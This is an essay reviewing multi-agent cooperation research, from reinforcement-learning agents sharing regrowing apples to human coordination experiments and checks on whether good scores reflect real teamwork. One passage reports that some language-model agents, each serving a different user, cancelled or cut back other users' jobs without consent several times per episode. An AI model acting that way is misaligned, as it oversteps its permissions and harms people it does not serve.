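Apples in Gathering always grow back. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples remained nearby. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of growing an apple if more than four apples lie within two cells, 5% if three or four do, and 1% if one or two do. If none do, nothing grows there until the next episode. Agents can again use a beam, and one hit removes an agent for 25 steps.

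An agent alone on a small board learned to harvest apples without exhausting the stock. But agents in a group began by wandering around and picking apples as they came across them. For about the first 900 episodes, the stock stayed healthy and the total harvest was close to the highest it ever reached. Then the agents became good at finding apples. They stripped the board about halfway through each episode, and at the worst point they collected less than half as much as when they had acted at random.

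From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level. This happened because the agents learned to remove rivals with the beam, first when apples were scarce and later even when there were plenty. With some agents always out of the game, fewer harvested at once and the stock survived. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used up the apples much more often.

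The group harvested sustainably because its members kept each other away from the apples. Perolat and colleagues could see this because they also measured how much time agents spent out of the game. A researcher who looked only at the total harvest might conclude that the agents had learned restraint.

In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had a beam. It guarded a small territory, kept the apples there growing and earned more than the others, who generally used up the apples on the rest of the board. When all the agents had beams, walls with a single entrance made territories easier to defend and returns more unequal.

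The researchers also compared the average returns of agents that used the beam and agents that did not, in groups with different numbers of each. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam no matter what the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. The group would have earned the most if seven agents did not use it.

### Envy and guilt

Researchers can also change how agents behave by changing what the agents value. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tested this with groups of five agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Their Harvest game has the same kind of regrowing apples. In their Cleanup game, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In either game, an agent can spend 1 point to fine another agent 50 points. Agents that valued only their own rewards did badly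 in both games.

The researchers then gave agents a dislike of inequality, using a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. For two agents, agent 1's utility is

U₁ = r₁ − α max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − β max(r₁ − r₂, 0)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two agents' rewards. The symbol α now stands for how strongly agent 1 dislikes having less than its partner, not for the learning rate, and β stands for how strongly it dislikes having more. Hughes and colleagues compare these two dislikes to envy and guilt. In larger groups, the formula averages the differences over the other agents. Because agents collect apples at different times, the program compares their recent rewards, with older ones counting for less.

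Suppose an envious agent with α = 5 and β = 0 has 2 points and its partner has 6. Its utility is 2 − 5 × 4 = −18. If it gives up 1 point to fine its partner, it has 1 point and its partner has −44. Its utility rises to 1 because it is no longer behind. The same fine would only lower a selfish agent's score from 2 to 1. An agent's utility can therefore depend on its partner's reward without increasing when its partner does better.

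In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that took too many, but the fines used up much of the group's gains. Guilt helped only slightly. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did well, with two members regularly clearing the waste for everyone. Envy did not help there, because a fine does not directly make cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked only when enough of the group shared it, and Hughes and colleagues describe the guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

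When the researchers delayed the extra rewards and penalties for inequality, the benefit disappeared. They conclude that inequality aversion works partly as an early warning. An agent receives the penalty as soon as someone takes too much, long before the orchard is bare, so it can more easily learn to link the penalty to the overharvesting.

### A weight on the partner's reward

A simpler method is to give the partner's reward a weight, w:

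U₁ = r₁ + w·r₂

An agent that gives its partner's reward a weight of w is selfish at w = 0 and counts both rewards equally at w = 1. Suppose the agent gains 1 point by picking the last apple in a patch, and its partner loses 2 points later as a result. The agent values picking it at 1 − 2w, so it leaves the apple if w is above 1/2.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine games of this kind, including Harvest and Cleanup, in software that trains agents at least 50 times faster than an earlier standard set of games. In one test, each agent kept part of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. The columns below show how much weight an agent placed on another agent's reward relative to its own, and the numbers are average returns after training.

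| Game | 0 (selfish) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (shared reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open board | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, two separate rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Mining, where gold takes teamwork | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |

In these runs, selfish learners again did badly in both of the older games. On the open Harvest board, they got about a sixth of the best return. Perolat and colleagues' selfish agents eventually recovered by fighting, but these did not, and the boards and learning methods differ too much to say why.

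The new results also partly support an earlier argument by Hughes and colleagues that rewarding every agent for the group's total is ineffective, because some agents become lazy and live off the others' work. In Cleanup, a fully shared reward produced little more than half of the best return, which fits this explanation. But on all the Harvest boards, the shared reward gave the best results.

Aiming for equality was less useful. In another test, Guo and colleagues penalised agents when the division of rewards departed from a target. On the open Harvest board, agents that aimed for equal rewards had a return of 68, compared with 80 for those that aimed to keep everything for themselves. One possible reason is that rewards are also equal when no apples are left for anyone. Agents with a fully altruistic target reached 255, though too much altruism could lead some agents to leave apples uneaten.

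Guo and colleagues then mixed agents trained on a shared reward with agents trained on their own rewards. On the open Harvest board, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns by taking the last apples in each patch. With two rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to do this, because a lone one that emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

### Empathy in the prisoner's dilemma

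*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* varies prediction separately from regard for the partner. Its agents play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with no grid. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

An agent has an empathy weight, λ, and prefers actions with a low value of

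G = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other

where G_self and G_other are the expected payoffs of the agent and its partner, with the sign reversed. An agent that is learning about its partner also gets credit for information, which is left out here.

Suppose an agent looks only one round ahead and expects its partner to cooperate with probability c. Cooperating instead of defecting costs the agent 1 point if its partner defects and 2 if its partner cooperates. It gives the partner 4 extra points in the first case and 3 in the second. The net advantage of cooperating is therefore

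(1 − λ)(−1 − c) + λ(4 − c) = 5λ − 1 − c

If the partner is certain to defect, cooperating is better once λ is above 0.2. If the partner is certain to cooperate, λ has to be above 0.4, because an agent gains more by exploiting a cooperator. An agent with λ = 0.3 should therefore do the opposite of what it expects its partner to do, as in the corner swap. An agent with λ above 0.4 should cooperate whatever it expects.

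The simulations broadly match this. When the agents had the same weight and learned about each other, both cooperated in about 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7. The rise is gradual because the agents choose with some randomness. For agents that do not learn about each other, a mathematical approximation gives the steepest rise at λ = 0.451.

The threshold is less clear when the weights differ. With learning switched off, one agent's weight at 0.2 and its partner's fixed at 0.7, both agents cooperated in 49% of rounds in one set of runs but only 1.8% in another. The paper does not explain the difference.

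When agents had learned to predict their partners but had λ = 0, the two almost never both cooperated. Pairs with the same ability to predict and λ = 0.6 did so in 95% of rounds. The study concludes that prediction alone does not produce cooperation, which depends on valuing the partner's outcome.

The result of this comparison was almost guaranteed, because the agents looked only one round ahead and at λ = 0 the advantage of cooperating is −1 − c, which is negative whatever the agent predicts. Looking two rounds ahead changes the result against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. If tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, a selfish agent that cooperates now and defects in the next round earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while one that defects twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. If the agent makes a new two-round plan every round, it keeps cooperating with no regard for its partner.

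In the study's test against tit-for-tat with λ = 0.3, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised cooperation from 47% to 95%. When two learning agents that barely reciprocated played each other, planning further ahead slightly reduced cooperation.

A fixed empathy weight also leaves an agent open to exploitation. Against a partner that always defected, an agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating and earned nothing, while its partner earned 5 points per round. It predicted its partner's defections almost perfectly, but its weight did not change in response.

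### Is the cooperation put in by hand?

One objection to these experiments is that researchers tell agents to value their partners and then find that they cooperate. This is true of the one-round choice in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation follows from the formula once λ is above 0.4, and the simulation mostly checks the arithmetic. Hughes and colleagues raise the same objection to a fully shared reward, which they say "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism". But they also chose their agents' envy and guilt, and they leave open whether such preferences could evolve.

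The objection is weaker for the grids, because a designer who gives an agent a weight on others' rewards does not tell it to leave the last apple or clean a river, and the agent may fail to learn either. The same weight of 0.25 raised the return from 0 to 1,260 in Cleanup but only from 67 to 70 on the open Harvest board. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the weight alone. Experiments like these can show how much regard for others a task requires, which kind works, and how well it works alongside selfish partners.

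These tests cannot show that an agent has cooperative motives of its own. Researchers know that an agent values its partner's reward because they wrote that into its goal, and they cannot safely infer it from the agent's behaviour. For example, the peaceful agents in Gathering had no regard for each other, and neither did the group whose fighting saved the apples.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* models evolution when complicated strategies are penalised. In a single game, selection favours a simple fixed action, and regard for others can become worthwhile only across several games. An agent that cooperates in one grid world may therefore have a fixed habit that happens to work there.

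Researchers could run a better test by moving two peaceful agents from a rich Gathering board to a poor one and continuing to train them. In the earlier calculation, a successful attack shifts 2.5 apples from the victim to the attacker. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to learn to shoot, but one that values both agents' apples equally does not. If the agents stay peaceful, the researchers would still need to check that they are able to learn to shoot.

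### Language-model agents with a shared budget

With language models, researchers usually do not set a weight on anyone's reward. The models' behavior depends on both their training and the user's request, so it is harder to tell why they fail to share.

Groups of agents can use shared resources poorly for reasons that have little to do with greed. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports tests with five models in which groups of agents chose between two services. After seeing a shared record, agents from four of the models sent nearly all their requests to the same service and completed about 6 jobs per group. Agents choosing independently with the best probabilities would have averaged 7.4. Gemini's agents used both services but favoured the one that the other models rarely used, and completed only 4.9. All five models also fell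 short without the shared record, so sharing it did not create the problem.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different person. It used four simulated settings without grids: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge their code before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and people placing a group order or making a group booking. In each setting, it compared a team of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could send each other messages.

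| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The teams that shared a computing budget did far worse without messages, reaching 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5. At the clinic, agents could also read shared notes, and with four of the five models, teams without messages did at least as well as teams with them.

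Unlike a team member, a coordinator serves every user, sees all their requests, and has no one to wait for. The gap between the coordinator and the team therefore does not show that team members were selfish. Its causes varied between settings.

With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own improved the results at every size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

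GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode on average, and Opus 5 never did. These counts rely on another model's judgement of consent. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario. As with the fighting over regrowing apples, a higher group total did not mean that the agents were treating each other well.

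At the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but offered an urgent patient a later date or another alternative instead of moving a routine appointment. Telling agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%. Its coordinator's rate was 84%.

In the group orders and bookings, a communication problem can easily look like disregard for others. Someone almost always sent the special request to the agent that completed the order, but the message was in that agent's context in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the final step until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in an ordinary rerun. Unread messages were only part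 of the problem, because agents that had the request in their context in the original runs still honoured it only 56–68% of the time.

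## People playing on the same grids

Psychologists have had people play on small grids much like those used for artificial agents, with similar collision rules. Their experiments show how people fare on grids where identical programs often get stuck, and test specific ideas about how people coordinate.

### Cooperating and competing over repeated rounds

For *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (2016), Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues recruited about 50 pairs of people online for each of four grid games. Each player could see both players' coloured circles and the goals, and the two chose their moves simultaneously. A player who reached a goal of their own colour got 10 points and ended the round, so both could score only by arriving on the same turn. Players lost a point for each attempted move but none for waiting. If both tried to enter the same cell, one of them got it at random. Each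 pair played one game for 30 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and each player received a bonus proportional to their points.

Two of the games were coordination games. In one, the players could succeed by going either clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as both went the same way. The other two were social dilemmas, in which a player could gain by rushing for a goal at the other's expense. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate such a dilemma with a payoff table. Both players get 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both compete. If only one competes, that player gets 8 and the other loses 1.

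The researchers counted a round as cooperative if both players reached a goal. Some pairs settled on a cooperative plan in every game, but both players reached a goal more often in the coordination games. The average did not show how widely pairs differed, so the researchers sorted the pairs in each game into a high-cooperating and a low-cooperating group. The sorting method always produces two groups, so the result does not show that there are two distinct kinds of pair.

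Their model of the players can plan in two ways. In its cooperative mode, an agent imagines a single planner that controls both players and maximises

U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the two players' rewards and w is the weight on the first. The agent works out the best joint plan and carries out its own half. In its competitive mode, it plans only for itself and chooses the best reply to a rival that ignores it, like an agent of theory-of-mind order 1.

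After each round, the agent uses the other player's moves to estimate whether that player is cooperating or competing, and it can then respond in kind. Suppose it starts with even odds, and the two players arrive together 90% of the time when the other player is cooperating. In a dilemma, a competing player might allow this only 10% of the time, so one joint arrival raises the estimated chance of cooperation to 90%. In a coordination game, two competing players might arrive together half the time by luck, so one joint arrival raises the estimate to only 64%.

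The agent also learns w, which helps when one player has to go round the other. In one dilemma, the player who goes round earns 7 points and the one who waits earns 9. If player 1 went round last time, the model infers a lower w and predicts that player 1 will go round again. The players can therefore develop a priority rule without a designer setting one, although the rule may favour whichever player holds out longer.

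The researchers gave the model each pair's earlier rounds, had it predict the next round, and compared the predicted and actual rates of cooperation across pairs. The table shows the correlations for the full model and for two versions with only one mode each.

| Game | Both modes | Competitive mode only | Cooperative mode only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordination game | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Second coordination game | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
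| First dilemma | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Second dilemma | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

Neither mode alone is enough, especially in the dilemmas. But the full model's high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. A rule that predicts each round will end like the one before would also correlate almost perfectly with the data, because its predicted total of joint arrivals from round 2 to round 30 can differ from the real total by at most one. This measure therefore cannot distinguish reasoning about a partner's intentions from expecting the last outcome to repeat.

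### Learning a norm and taking it to a new board

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, studied how people settle on one of several equally good ways to pass each other. In their Hallway task, two players start at opposite ends of a 5×3 grid, each on the other's goal. They have to reach their goals on the same turn, which takes at least six steps, and they can pass only if they use different rows. Each player received $2.00 for taking part and $0.10 for every joint success.

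The researchers recruited 25 pairs for 20 rounds each and analysed the 23 that succeeded in more than half their rounds. On average, these pairs succeeded in 17.5 rounds, 15.2 of them in the minimum number of steps. Players changed rows from one round to the next only 14% of the time.

Ho and colleagues compared this with two models. The first predicts the partner's row from its past choices and picks a best reply. If player 1 has just passed through the centre and player 2 along the top, player 1 expects player 2 to use the top again, so the centre and the bottom look equally good. For the same reason, player 2 has no preference between the top and the bottom. If both choose at random, they repeat the successful arrangement a quarter of the time and collide on the bottom row a quarter of the time.

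The second model learns a norm, which it represents as an extra reward that both players are assumed to share:

total reward = own reward + θ·Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) lists features of the state, such as whether player 2 is above the row of its goal, and θ represents which of them the pair favours. After player 2 passes along the top in one round, both agents infer from the same events that the pair prefers this, and they keep doing it.

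People changed rows about as rarely as the norm model and much less often than the best-response model. They collided more often than one model and less often than the other. But the best-response model changes rows so often because the researchers had it choose at random between equally good options. If it kept its previous choice when options tied, it would also stay with a successful arrangement. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that future studies need to rule this out.

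In a second experiment, 45 new pairs played ten rounds on a board where they could walk straight through the entrances in its walls, then ten on a board where they first had to move up to reach the entrances. The researchers excluded three pairs. The players' usual rows on the second board depended on the rows they had used on the first. A mixture of norms defined relative to the goals (79%) and to the entrances (21%) best explained the pattern, with none defined by the players' positions relative to each other.

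This is good evidence that people carry something over to a new board. What they carry over could be a shared norm, but a private habit of passing above one's goal would produce a similar pattern. Each player also kept the same partner, so the experiment did not test whether they would apply the norm with a stranger.

### Fairness and simplicity

In *People balance joint reward, fairness and complexity to develop social norms*, Yu and Thompson (2024) used a parking game to develop the idea of norms as joint plans. Players don't move in this game, but they face the same problem of having to choose differently from each other. In each of 12 rounds, two people simultaneously picked one of four spots, two orange and two purple. They paid a high price if they chose the same spot and got a discount if they chose different spots of the same colour. Each player earned $12.50 an hour plus a bonus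 for keeping costs down.

The study included 144 pairs of players, and each pair used one of three car parks. The table shows what the two players would pay per round, in virtual money, under three possible norms.

| Car park | One orange spot each | One purple spot each | Taking turns on purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 10 | 8 and 13 | 10.5 each on average |
| 2 | 10 and 10 | 1 and 13 | 7 each on average |
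| 3 | 10 and 10 | 8 and 1 | 4.5 each on average |

In the first car park, the great majority of pairs settled on orange. In the second, orange was still the most common norm, although taking turns on purple would have been just as fair and 30% cheaper. More pairs failed to settle on any norm than in the first. Fixed purple spots were about 35 percentage points more common in the third car park than in the second, but few pairs took turns in either.

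Yu and Thompson's model scores each joint plan by its total reward and fairness, minus a penalty for complexity. The penalty depends on the length of the shortest program that generates the plan. Repeating the same pair of choices needs one operation, while taking turns needs two. The model matched the observed mix of norms much better than versions that left out either the complexity penalty or both reward and fairness.

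The researchers also fitted the model to 1,000 random data sets, because a model that can fit any data explains little. It fitted the real data better than it fitted almost all of the random sets. This test is more demanding than a high correlation alone, but the model covers only the norms that pairs end up with, not how they learn them from round to round.

Yu and Thompson partly attribute the shift to purple in the third car park to the smaller gap between the players, 7 instead of 12. Self-interest could also explain it. In the second car park, the worse-off player pays 13 on purple and would do better on orange. In the third, even the worse-off player pays only 8 on purple, so both prefer it.

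### Cooking with a machine

Kitchen experiments have also put people and programs on the same team. In *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, Lim, Tio and Ong (2020) had 111 people make soup in five grid kitchens. Twenty-seven worked with a planner that lacked theory of mind, 28 with a planner that had it, and 56 in human pairs. A soup earned 150 points if it was served the moment it was ordered, and one point less for each step of delay. The human pairs could not talk, gesture or make eye contact, because the programs could not communicate either.

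The simpler planner picked jobs by their importance and distance, without considering its partner. The planner with theory of mind also used its partner's last move to infer which job the partner was doing. If both had picked the same job and the partner was closer to it, the planner switched to another.

People scored about 122 points more per kitchen with the theory-of-mind planner than with the simpler one (95% confidence interval 70 to 174). Teams of two simple planners averaged 488 points. Replacing one simple planner with a theory-of-mind planner added 27 points, and replacing the second added another 61. The benefit was largest in kitchens with long walks between jobs, where duplicated trips wasted the most time.

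The pairs of theory-of-mind planners did well here, whereas Mu and colleagues' pairs of order-1 agents mostly failed. Distance probably explains the difference. Both planners follow the same rule, so when one is closer to the onions, it goes ahead and its partner stops. If both were equally close, neither would give way.

Lim and colleagues point out that their rule amounts to a simple heuristic, "if my partner is closer, they have it covered". They did not test a planner that applied this heuristic to every job without inferring its partner's intentions, so the experiment cannot show how much the inference contributed.

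Human pairs scored highest. Some learned to pass ingredients across a chopping board, so that one person took one step and the other took three, instead of one person walking eight steps. The programs could not learn to do this, so their lower scores may have been due as much to missing skills as to a poorer understanding of their partners.

### Bayesian Delegation

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, built a program that can decide to share a job as well as leave it to its partner. Their method, Bayesian Delegation, keeps a probability for every way of assigning the available sub-tasks to the cooks. With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four assignments, two in which the cooks split up and two in which they work together. After each step, the program updates the probabilities:

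P(assignment | moves) ∝ P(assignment) × P(moves | assignment)

To get the last term, it works out how useful each cook's moves would be for the sub-task in question.

Suppose all four assignments start at 25%. Each cook has a 60% chance of stepping towards the ingredient for its own sub-task and a 20% chance of stepping towards the other ingredient. If one cook then steps towards the tomato and the other towards the lettuce, the assignment that matches those moves rises to 56%. If both do the same again, it rises to 81%. The program acts on the most likely assignment. If the cooks have different sub-tasks, it plans around its partner. If they share one, it makes a joint plan and carries out its own part, as in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' cooperative mode.

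Wang and colleagues compared five kinds of agent in three kitchens with three recipes. The table shows the average number of steps to finish, with a limit of 100.

| Agent | How it decides | With a copy | With the other four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | Starts by favouring quick jobs, then updates | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| Uniform Priors | Starts with equal probabilities, then updates | 50.4 | 48.8 |
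| Fixed Beliefs | Favours quick jobs and ignores its partner's moves | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Divide and Conquer | Updates, but never shares a job | 71.6 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | Picks its own quickest job | 71.1 | 63.4 |

When paired with copies of itself, Bayesian Delegation was much faster than the two agents that could not share a job. In a kitchen split by a counter, those agents could not plan to pass food across. But Bayesian Delegation beat Fixed Beliefs by only 2.3 steps, which could easily be chance because each average had a standard error of about 1.5 steps. Learning from a partner's moves seems to have added little in pairs. It may matter more in larger teams, since three copies of Bayesian Delegation took 34.5 steps and three agents with Fixed Beliefs took 41.3.

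With other partners, the three agents that could share jobs were within two steps of each other. Bayesian Delegation worked with unfamiliar programs, but hardly better than an agent that started with no idea of who would do what. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) conclude in the journal version of *Too Many Cooks* that the results "argue for the centrality of ToM" (theory of mind), but the scores are stronger evidence for the importance of being able to plan a shared job.

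For a separate comparison with people, the researchers paid participants $0.80 to watch six scenes of two cooks at work, without playing, and rate how likely each cook was to be doing each sub-task, alone or with the other. After screening, they analysed 51 judgements from each of 45 people. Bayesian Delegation's probabilities matched the average ratings better than those of the other four agents. The comparison favoured it somewhat, because the researchers had used the same ratings to set how rational cooks are in its model.

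*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) reports a similarly close match between model and human judgements when people watched several hunters move on a grid and judged who was cooperating with whom. Both studies support the models as accounts of how observers interpret behaviour. Someone playing as a cook has less time to interpret a partner's behaviour and has to act on that interpretation, and Wang and colleagues never paired their program with a human cook.

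### Moving continuously

In all these games, players act in steps. Lewen, Ivanov and colleagues in Göttingen instead let players move continuously in *Continuous dynamics of cooperation and competition in social decision-making* (2025). The two players in each pair sat on opposite sides of a transparent screen, so they could see each other as well as the game. Each player steered a cursor with a mouse and collected a target by holding the cursor on it for a second.

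There were always three targets. One player could take the first alone for 7 cents. The other two required both players. One of these paid 5 cents to one player and 2 cents to the other, and the remaining target reversed those amounts. The players could not talk. They played two 20-minute blocks, and a die roll decided which block's earnings they received.

The researchers analysed 58 pairs after excluding four whose behaviour changed abruptly. Most pairs settled into a stable pattern within ten minutes. Single targets made up at most 10% of the targets collected in 14 cooperative pairs and at least 90% in 14 competitive pairs. The other 30 pairs mixed cooperation and competition. Most pairs that changed during the early minutes became more cooperative.

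Players often communicated by where they moved. While one collected the single target, the other sometimes waited on a joint target as an invitation. Partners accepted 88% of these invitations, and 79% when the new single target was closer. Players also moved in curves when they started too early, changed their minds or adjusted to each other, especially when their next choice was hard to predict.

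Lewen and colleagues estimate that in many pairs the more skilled player could have earned more by competing, up to €8.70 more in one case. The Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization's *How coordination emerges during real-time social interaction* (2025) presents this as a sign that prosocial tendencies can outweigh individual advantage. In their paper, Lewen and colleagues also consider less generous motives, such as saving effort or keeping decisions simple. Their estimate assumes that the skill gap would stay the same if the pair competed more.

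### What discrete steps remove

On a grid with simultaneous moves, a player cannot see a partner start to move, slow down or hesitate. A player can wait for a whole step, but the partner sees this only after both have chosen their moves.

Small differences in timing can settle who goes first. If two people choose at random between two gaps at the same moment, they pick the same gap half the time. Now suppose each sets off at a random moment within the same second, and the later one takes the free gap if they have had a fifth of a second to notice the other move. The two set off too close together to react 36% of the time, and pick the same gap in half of those cases, or 18% overall. The slower person only has to respond to what they see, so neither needs a theory of the other's mind, a label or a norm.

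Identical programs on a grid therefore face a harder problem in this respect than two people in a real corridor. Their failures may be weak evidence of how they would do if they could watch each other move. A forecast that helps an agent on a grid may also be less useful when the agent can see what the other is doing.

Lewen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people cooperated more when repeated interactions were continuous rather than step-by-step, but their own study had no step-by-step version for comparison. In *Beyond discrete social decisions*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) say the study's design provided continuous movement, face-to-face contact and immediate feedback. Every pair had all three, so their separate effects remain unknown.

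### The same score by different means

Lewen and colleagues built a statistical model that correctly predicted which target a pair would collect next 87% of the time. It used the distances to the targets, the pair's general preference and last two choices, and whether there was an invitation. The model made accurate predictions without representing the players' beliefs or goals, although the players may well have been thinking about each other's intentions.

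If a model behaves like people do, its mechanisms are enough to produce the pattern the researchers measured. The match is also evidence against rival models that don't produce the pattern. It does not show that people use the same mechanisms, since a different process may produce the same pattern.

Scores are even less informative because, as in the corner swap, agents can do well by following fixed habits. If one program always took the top of the Hallway and the other always took the bottom, they would succeed in all 20 rounds, compared with 17.5 for people.

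Researchers could learn more about how people coordinate by telling a player, after ten successful rounds in the Hallway, that a new partner has taken over. A player who relies on an understanding with the old partner would then have a reason to be more careful, but one who is just repeating a successful route would not.

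## What a good score leaves out

Two agents may score well on a grid because they work together, because each works well alone, or because of a quirk in the program. Researchers who checked which of these explained a score have often found little teamwork.

### Predators that hunt side by side

Atif and Atif trained two predators to chase two prey on 5×5 and 8×8 boards. A predator can catch a prey alone, by ending a step on the same cell. An episode ends after two catches or 200 steps. The researchers varied which side was faster and whether the agents could tire, which gave six settings.

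In each setting, the researchers compared two ways of learning. Independent learners each keep a table of values for their own five actions. Central learners share one table, which covers all 25 pairs of actions two agents can take, and learn from the team's total reward. Sharing a table might help them coordinate. The researchers trained agents in every combination of setting and learning method for 200,000 episodes with each of ten seeds, and each seed had its own obstacles and random numbers. Before measuring coordination, they recorded and time-stamped twelve predictions and the rules for judging them.

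Two skilled predators will catch prey quickly even if they ignore each other. To separate teamwork from skill, Atif and Atif asked whether "the pair beats its parts". Write C(1, 2) for the catches per step of the trained pair, C(1, r) and C(r, 2) for each trained predator with a partner that moves at random, and C(r, r) for two random predators. The pair's gain from hunting together is then

gain = [C(1, 2) − C(r, r)] − [C(1, r) − C(r, r)] − [C(r, 2) − C(r, r)]

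Suppose two predators that act at random make 2 catches per 100 steps, and replacing either one with a trained predator raises this to 5. Each trained predator adds 3 catches, so two that ignore each other should make about 8. If they make 10, the extra 2 come from hunting together, whereas a total of 8 would mean that hunting together added nothing.

The four pairings of predator and prey methods and the six settings gave 24 combinations. On the 5×5 board, in 20 of the 24, both trained predators were close to the prey at capture more often than random predators were. In 21, they were less likely than random predators to stand on opposite sides of a prey, and the pair outperformed its individual members in only two. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce the same pattern, even though their closeness at capture looks like pack hunting.

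Under the rules fixed beforehand, those two cases were enough to refute the main prediction, which was that trained predators would coordinate little. Both cases disappeared when the agents always took their best moves instead of moving at random 10% of the time. On the 8×8 board, the pair never outperformed its parts. Only three of the eleven predictions whose results the paper reports held up fully.

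Central learning didn't help much either. Against the same opponents, central predators took up to 18 steps longer to finish, and central prey lasted up to 24 fewer steps. Central learners normally choose their actions separately, each averaging over everything its partner might do. When both predators instead carried out the best pair of actions in their shared table, they needed 23.7 steps instead of 40.8 on the 5×5 board with faster prey that never tired, but they were 6–15% slower on the 8×8 board.

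A lone predator could always succeed in this task. Atif and Atif wrote a version that takes two predators per catch, but did not run it. Their results are good evidence that predators can catch prey together without teamwork, but much weaker evidence about whether central learning helps when a team is necessary.

### Why a tie-break picked the winner

The agents trained for the same number of episodes on both boards, so they left many moves untried on the much larger 8×8 board, and those moves had an odd advantage.

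All values in the tables start at zero, and most rewards in this task are negative, so an action usually looks worse once an agent has tried it. If an agent's five actions in some state have the values −12, −9, 0, 0 and −15, it prefers the two it has not tried. On 51–82% of their state visits on the 8×8 board, independent predators preferred an action they had never tried in that state. For central predators, the figure was 87–94%. On the 5×5 board, neither figure went above 27%.

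Several untried actions often have the same value, zero, so the code needs a rule for choosing among them. In the usual code, independent learners take the first action in the list, which here was a step to the right, while central learners choose at random. With these defaults, games between independent learners ended sooner than games between central learners in five of the six settings on the 8×8 board. When both methods broke ties at random, games between central learners ended sooner in five of the six. On the 5×5 board, switching to random tie-breaking changed the length of games by at most two steps.

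Even the corrected result could mislead, because predators and prey used the same method in these games, and a short game can mean either good predators or bad prey. Against the same prey, central predators were slower in every comparison on the 8×8 board. Games between central predators and central prey ended sooner mainly because the prey were easy to catch.

The tie rule also produced false signs of coordination. Predators that shared the habit of stepping right tended to move the same way, so each one's move better predicted the other's. A researcher who measured only this link would have reported teamwork, although the predators gained nothing from hunting together.

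Atif and Atif recommend three checks for studies that store values in a table:

1. Play trained agents and random agents against the same random opponents, to see whether the trained ones learned anything.
2. Measure how many states and joint actions the agents tried, and how often they had never tried the action they preferred.
3. Give all methods the same rule for breaking ties, and report it.

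The agents on the 8×8 board passed the first check with every seed, and only the second check showed why the comparison was unreliable. Two board sizes are not enough to establish a trend, but the researchers expect the problem to get worse on larger boards unless the agents also get more training.

### Equal returns, different behaviour

Return can also stay the same while behaviour changes a lot. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) introduces a test in which agents choose among jobs scattered over an area, travel to them and do them. If several agents choose the same job, the nearest gets it and the others stand idle for that step.

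The researchers compared up to nine learning methods in nine versions of this task, which gave 276 pairs of methods. In 121 pairs, the two methods' average returns were within 1% of each other. Of these, 38 differed at least twofold in forced idling, and 31 in how often agents chose the same job.

Ratios like these can make small differences look large. With five agents and 100 jobs, two methods had returns of 6,090 and 6,144. One left an average of 0.017 agents idle each time agents chose jobs, and the other left 0.135, eight times as many. But even the higher figure means only about one wasted agent step in every seven decisions. The returns were also uncertain by about 4% either way, so the test could have missed a real difference of more than 1%.

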